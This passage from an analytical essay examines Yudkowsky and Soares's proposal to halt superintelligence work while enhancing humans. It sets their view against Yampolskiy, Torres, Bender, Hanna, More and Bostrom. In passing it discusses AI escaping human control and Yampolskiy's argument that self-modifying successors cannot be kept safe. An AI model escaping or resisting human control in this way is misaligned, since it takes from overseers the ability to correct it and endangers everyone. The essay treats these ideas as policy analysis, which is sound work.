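His main reason for preferring people is that they come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as the rest of us, and we have practised judging who is kind all our lives. He raised this again on 9 January 2026 in an online debate held by the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, he said that many humans start out friendly and that it is possible to tell whether a treatment has made them smarter. He also had some hope for a hundred "extremely paranoid" software copies of people, who would modify one of the group, watch what happened and proceed from there.

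The comparison with AI is persuasive for modest improvements but becomes weaker as they get larger, because nobody has experience of people far outside the human range. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that breeding people to be inhumanly nice would change other traits too, with strange results. His plan keeps the changes modest, but it involves changing minds early on, when his fun theory would have called for changing people's surroundings.

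*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives a biological reason for caution, known as Algernon's law. If intelligence helped our ancestors reproduce, evolution should already have made any easy change to the brain that would have increased it. Any improvement it missed may therefore have a hidden drawback. There are exceptions, because biologists can select more strongly than nature did and use resources that evolution lacked. *HIA and X-risk part 2* similarly considers the possibility that gains of 30 or 50 IQ points would make some other trait worse.

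The people chosen for the project might also use their abilities to take power. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this, and would look for visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. These precautions are sensible, but institutions already struggle to restrain clever people. Several of Carlsmith's readers doubted that anyone, themselves included, would stay trustworthy with enough power.

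tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a quick argument that augmentation would make human extinction less likely on balance. Making everyone less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if our present level were the safest possible, so more intelligence would probably help. But the first step is doubtful. Chimpanzees will never build a superintelligence, and a slightly duller humanity might take centuries longer to do it. Smarter people would also be better at building dangerous AI, and this is a good reason to put the halt first.

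### Decades against months

The halt would have to last a long time. A child born from an edited embryo in 2028 would be 22 in 2050 and would then need years to solve the problem. Treatments for adults could be quicker, but nobody has shown they would produce geniuses. In 2023 Yudkowsky doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people.

AI is improving on a very different timescale. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continued for two years, the length would double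 about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6) before the child born in 2028 started school. It would grow about a hundredfold, to roughly 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, and the trend may slow. But even if each doubling took three years, seven would occur before that child turned 22. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that augmentation cannot win a race against AI, and say it is not a plan for surviving the next few years. The proposal therefore depends on the halt, which would have to hold for decades while chips and training methods kept improving.

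At the Humanity+ debate, Yudkowsky described how a halt might hold even if one country broke it. In his example, the United States and China agree that nobody will build superintelligence, North Korea tries anyway, and the two powers bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist on the panel, thought treaties could be more effective than people assume. But he warned that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to detect than the plants that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons.

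### What the delay would cost

Yudkowsky faced old friends at that debate. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), all four speakers had been active around the turn of the century on the Extropians mailing list, where much of modern transhumanism began. The philosopher Max More argued against excessive caution. He said that people are dying of ageing, and that if superintelligence could cure it, blocking superintelligence would also lead to deaths. He also feared that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a halt. The event announcement, *AI and Human Change*, describes his alternative as progress guided by informed risk-taking.

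More is right about how many lives are at stake. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 1.8 billion would die during a thirty-year halt. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a superintelligence could prevent.

A short calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if we build it now, and *q* the chance if we wait. Let *d* be the share of people now alive who would die during the wait. If we count only people alive today, and care only about whether they reach the long lives that superintelligence might bring, waiting is better when

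(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

Suppose a fifth of them would die during the wait, and that waiting would lower the risk to 10%. The left side is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so waiting is better if the present risk is above 28%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should want to go ahead, while Yudkowsky, who thinks it close to certain that everyone would die, should want to wait. The calculation leaves out the ordinary years people would enjoy during the wait, which slightly strengthen the case for waiting.

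In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom takes the viewpoint of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and finds that accepting a high chance of catastrophe can be worthwhile. If a person has 40 years left, success would give her 1,400, and the only alternative is never to build it, then going ahead gives her more years on average at any risk below about 97%. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky needs a plan for the wait. For people who want very long lives, never building superintelligence is a poor alternative even to a very dangerous attempt, but waiting until it is safer could be much better than either.

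The balance shifts strongly toward waiting if future people count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that each year of delay in settling the universe loses an enormous number of possible lives. But the universe will remain usable for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A thirty-year delay is tiny by comparison. He added that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry.

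Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about both groups, and at their estimate of the risk both calculations favour waiting. Yudkowsky told the other panellists that they disagreed about facts and predictions, not values. More did not see why many AIs with different training would all turn against humanity. Yudkowsky answered that a thousand goals are no better than one if none of them is friendly to you. Sandberg hoped that enough layers of imperfect safeguards would be sufficient. Natasha Vita-More, the fourth speaker, complains on her page *human ai* that arguments like Yudkowsky's turn a possibility into a certainty.

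The debate concentrated on the present risk, but the risk after waiting matters just as much, and Yudkowsky's own pessimism complicates his case for waiting. If he is right that ordinary researchers would fail even with a century, a halt without augmentation would let people live out their ordinary lives but give them very little chance of the long ones he wants for them. Other dangers would continue in the meantime. He joked at the debate that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every eighteen months. He also wants controls on biotechnology, the field that would have to supply most of his methods for making people smarter.

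## How he differs from people who reject superintelligence outright

Yudkowsky would lift the halt once people knew how to build superintelligence safely. Some other opponents would never lift it, and others think the debate is a distraction. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can keep a superintelligence safe. The philosopher Émile Torres agrees, and thinks even a safe one would be bad, because the people who want it hope to replace our species. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard superintelligence as hype that hides the harm AI companies are already doing.

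### Yampolskiy and the problem of later versions

Torres quotes Yampolskiy with approval in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 17 October 2025). Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so a safety guarantee would have to cover every later version as well as the first. He compares giving such a guarantee to building a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible.

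Suppose version *k* has a chance *ε*ₖ of turning out unsafe even though every earlier version was safe. The chance that they all stay safe is

(1 − *ε*₁)(1 − *ε*₂)(1 − *ε*₃)…

If the risk is one in a thousand for each version, the chance that every version is safe is about 37% after a thousand versions and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand. But if the first risk is 1% and each later risk is half the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many versions there are. So the argument depends on whether a safe AI would be better at making its successor safe than its makers were at making it safe. It might be, since an AI whose goal is good outcomes has a strong reason not to create a successor with a different goal. Nobody has found a law of computing that rules this out the way conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion.

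In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment does not look "fundamentally unsolvable" to them, only far beyond the ability of the people now working on it. For the next few decades this disagreement with Yampolskiy changes little, because all three expect present researchers to fail. It matters more for what to do during a halt, since raising a generation of geniuses to solve alignment would be pointless if the problem were impossible. Yampolskiy's worry also applies to Yudkowsky's hope that people will slowly grow into far greater minds, because their values could drift too over thousands of rounds of improvement.

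### Bender, Hanna and the charge of hype

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term. They say that people who promise superintelligence will save humanity and people who fear it will kill humanity both exaggerate what ordinary software can do, and draw attention away from surveillance and the mistreatment of workers.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the prediction of superintelligence itself. He complains that believers rely on a story in which an AI slightly smarter than us builds a smarter one, and so on, without explaining how anyone would build the first. This is a fair complaint, but he also thinks nobody knows how to get AI anywhere near building advanced systems by itself, which is much harder to defend after the progress METR has measured.

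In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) similarly charges that the tech industry's warnings about a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. Such suspicion is reasonable when a company warns about a product it is selling, but it fits Yudkowsky badly because he and Soares want OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division to stop existing. A warning can still work as an advertisement, whatever its author intends, but that doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

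### A ban they might all support

The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| | Can people make superintelligence safe? | Would a safe one be desirable? | When should a ban end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | No | His argument does not depend on this | Never, if he is right about safety |
| Torres | No | No | Never |
| Bender and Hanna | They reject the premise that it is coming | They think the question distracts from present harms | They care more about rules for existing systems |
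| Yudkowsky | Yes in principle, but not with current methods | Yes | When people know how to build it safely |

On 22 October 2025, five days after the Truthdig article appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

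People who share Yampolskiy's view can support this wording because they expect that scientists will never have good grounds for such a consensus. Torres's allies can support it in the hope that the public will always refuse. Yudkowsky's allies can support it too, though his doubts about ordinary researchers give him reason to want a stricter test. People who agree with Bender and Hanna have the least reason to sign, because the statement treats superintelligence as a real prospect and does nothing about the harms Bender and Hanna describe.

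The agreement would last only as long as the conditions remained unmet. If scientists announced that they had solved alignment, some signers would want to go ahead and others would feel betrayed. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a similar disagreement over their plan to make humans smarter. They ask people who dislike the plan to join them in a halt anyway, and to argue afterwards about whether augmentation should be "illegal or subsidized".

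### Torres's case

Torres used to belong to the movement they now attack, and in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) they describe being an active member from 2009 to 2019. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism and six related schools of thought, including Effective Altruism and longtermism. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), they recall that a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil first horrified them and then convinced them that superintelligence was inevitable, so they embraced it. They now reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable or should be embraced.

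The Truthdig article relies on a distinction between two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out. Final extinction happens when it dies out without leaving successors. An asteroid that killed everyone next year would cause both. If people gradually turned themselves into digital minds until no biological humans remained, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction.

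Torres thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction, and that when they warn about the end of "humanity" they are counting our transhuman successors as human without saying so. If so, our species would end whether an AI escaped their control or did what they wanted.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives some support to this reading. It looks forward to a future where "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside strange new civilisations. The words in brackets allow for a future with nobody like us in it.

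But terminal extinction covers both a massacre by transhumans and a world where nobody dies and everyone freely chooses to change, which most people would judge very differently. The label "pro-extinctionist" is even broader. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres applies it both to efilists, who want conscious life to end, and to transhumanists, who want far more of it.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres distinguishes AI successionists, who want machines to displace us, from those who want people themselves to become something new. Torres places Yudkowsky in the second group and warns journalists that attacking only the successionists lets that group escape notice. This describes Yudkowsky more accurately than the Truthdig article does, because he opposes handing the world to whatever AI comes next.

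In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres goes further and argues that the founders of AI safety used "alignment" to mean making an AI bring about a cosmic utopia. Yudkowsky does hope an aligned superintelligence would help people build a wonderful future. But his test case for alignment is an AI that puts two strawberries on a plate without destroying the world, which even someone with no wish to leave Earth could want.

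Torres also blames the movement for starting the race, and much of this criticism holds up. Yudkowsky spent his early career trying to hasten superintelligence, and a *New York Times* profile that Torres discusses in November 2026 describes his work as a major influence on Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Torres goes too far in claiming that every major AI company in the race came directly out of the movement, since that hardly fits Meta.

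### Does the book hide what its authors want?

In Truthdig, Torres accuses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* of misleading its readers from the title onwards. Torres says the title really means that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future. That is roughly right, but the book's introduction restricts the claim to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Torres also quotes the authors' remark that humanity could still decide not to build it, which is true whether the decision is for thirty years or for ever.

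The authors have stated their hopes publicly. MIRI wrote in a 2024 footnote, which Torres quotes, that never building superintelligence would be tragic. MIRI's online supplement to the book expresses the same hope. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the same site, the authors endorse human intelligence augmentation and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. They expect many readers to dislike some of their views and say they list them "not to win your favor, but to make clear our honest beliefs".

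Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the online supplement that they left the debate about AI successors out of the book because it did not seem important to their core argument. That is a good reason as far as the claim that building superintelligence now would kill everyone is concerned. It is a weaker reason for readers deciding whether to join a political campaign, who might want to know that its leaders hope to see the ban lifted. Someone who read only the book could easily conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares would be content with a permanent ban. Torres is right to complain about that, though "hide" is too strong a word for something they have published under their own names.

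Torres also claims that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", which is wrong. That would have been a fair description of Yudkowsky in 1996, but he and Soares now want humanity to back off "for the foreseeable future", and their plan could take decades. Wanting superintelligence as soon as it is safe would not mean they were in a rush, any more than it would for people who want a new drug as soon as it is safe.

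### The recorded remarks

The Truthdig article's most damaging evidence comes from Yudkowsky's conversations. In late 2024 he debated the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Truthdig quotes him telling Wolfram, "It's not that I'm concerned about being replaced by a better organism", and adding that he feared the replacement would not be better. This supports Torres's view that the survival of *Homo sapiens* is not what Yudkowsky values most. It doesn't show that he would accept killing people to make room, because one generation can replace another without violence.

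According to the *Transcript* of Yudkowsky's 2023 Bankless appearance, the host asked him to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years and coexisting with a superintelligence, and to explain how it had happened. Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence" because it made him think of humans and cows. He predicted that if people were still alive, someone had solved alignment and the superintelligences were being "quite nice to them".

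He then wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children when people could have transhuman ones. He saw the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, but he compared deliberately having an unenhanced child to having "a very crippled child" when one could just as easily have a healthy one. He asked whether humans in their present form might be "too sad in some ways". He said the happy future looked like "beings of light" having fun in a vast computer powered by the Sun. He added that people might be sentimental enough to clear all the humans off the Earth and keep it as a park.

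Torres quotes most of this passage but omits some important sentences. Just after wondering whether humans are too sad, Yudkowsky laughed and said he had friends who disagreed with him "so much about this point". After the remark about a park, he suggested maintaining the Sun so that the park would outlast the Sun's natural life. In that context, he seems to be talking about preserving the Earth after people have moved elsewhere, not disposing of its inhabitants. He also said that this future had always been the point for everyone who had been involved for a long time, then corrected himself: "Maybe not literally everyone". Torres omits the correction and attributes the goal to everyone in AI safety.

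In October 2026, Torres wrote that Yudkowsky sees possible ethical reasons "to get rid of us". Yudkowsky's moral doubt was about creating new unenhanced people, and he had just defended the right of existing people to stay as they are. But his comparison with disability is harsh even in context. Torres can fairly call it a eugenic idea in the broad sense, because it involves judging which kinds of children people ought to have, although it lacks the force and sterilisation that gave eugenics its reputation.

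The third remark came in an exchange with Daniel Faggella, whose podcast The Trajectory asks guests what kind of "worthy successor" should follow humanity. Yudkowsky considered a hypothetical choice in which sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. Truthdig quotes him as saying "I would ultimately make that trade-off", but he insisted that we do not face such a choice. Torres reports that he would make the trade-off "happily", a word that is not in the quotation.

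Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres's case against the movement depends heavily on wild thought experiments like this one. The objection has some force here, because Yudkowsky believes both conditions are false. He thinks current methods would produce nothing that cares or has fun, and that waiting could give people a good future without any sacrifice. He also warned in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people who believe they have found a case for doing something terrible are usually fooling themselves.

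Still, Yudkowsky's answer to the thought experiment reveals what he values. He would give up everyone alive for a sufficiently good future, a trade many people would find monstrous however wonderful the successors were. Torres is right that this is a deep moral disagreement, even if it doesn't change what Yudkowsky wants governments to do now.

The remarks are also hard to reconcile with his rule that people should steer their own lives. Letting adults refuse brain upgrades follows the rule. An unborn child can't choose, so someone else has to, and Yudkowsky did not propose taking that choice away from parents. But clearing everyone off the Earth would break the rule unless everyone agreed to leave, and he did not mention asking them. The sacrifice would break it completely. He evidently treats self-direction as very valuable but not absolute. Similarly, he and Soares think industrialisation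 was worth London's coal smoke, even though the smoke killed bystanders.

### Room for ordinary humans

Torres predicts that our species would disappear, arguing that transhumans would have no reason to keep ordinary people around, since we would be useless to them and would use up resources. This prediction doesn't depend on anything Yudkowsky has said.

This seems hasty. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a solar-powered civilisation could leave the planet to ordinary humans and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky himself insists that beings who cared nothing for us would not make even that small sacrifice. But the beings in his good future do care about us, and people who care about their elderly parents do not abandon them for being unproductive.

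Ordinary humans might dwindle anyway, without anyone forcing them to. Suppose that in each generation 90% of unenhanced parents choose transhuman children, and that the population would otherwise stay the same size. After ten generations, 8.3 billion ordinary people would have become

8.3 billion × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 1.

The real number would probably be much higher, since the families who refused would tend to be those who cared most about refusing, and their children might share their views. Adults who had accepted eternal youth but no other upgrade could also live on indefinitely. The calculation does show that free choices could lead to terminal extinction, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have been wronged.

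A more serious problem is whether those choices would be free. Parents who wanted an ordinary child would know that she might be unable to follow most conversations or do any work that others needed. Yudkowsky worried that the citizens of the Culture felt useless beside the Minds, and ordinary humans could feel just as useless beside transhumans. He would let them keep their brains, but he has not explained how they would keep any influence over the world. This part of Torres's criticism still holds, even if Torres is wrong to claim that someone would get rid of us.

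Torres raises a related problem in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), which discusses other writers' plan to hand power to trustworthy superintelligences. Torres asks how this would happen when nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want it, and suspects that the planners have given the question little thought. Torres cites no survey to show that so few people want it, but the question also applies to Yudkowsky, because his superintelligence would set up stable rules for people who had never wanted a superintelligence.

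The same article quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks a permanent ban would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He has a point, since a permanent ban would also decide for everyone who wanted the longer life that superintelligence might offer. But later generations could repeal a ban, while they might be unable to undo a superintelligence. That is a good reason to wait for broad public agreement as well as a technical solution. Yudkowsky mentions only the technical solution in his stated condition for ending the halt. Torres is already trying to influence the public and its representatives, and in November 2026 announced plans for an institute to oppose the movement's ideas. Torres hopes to persuade young progressives newly elected to Congress.
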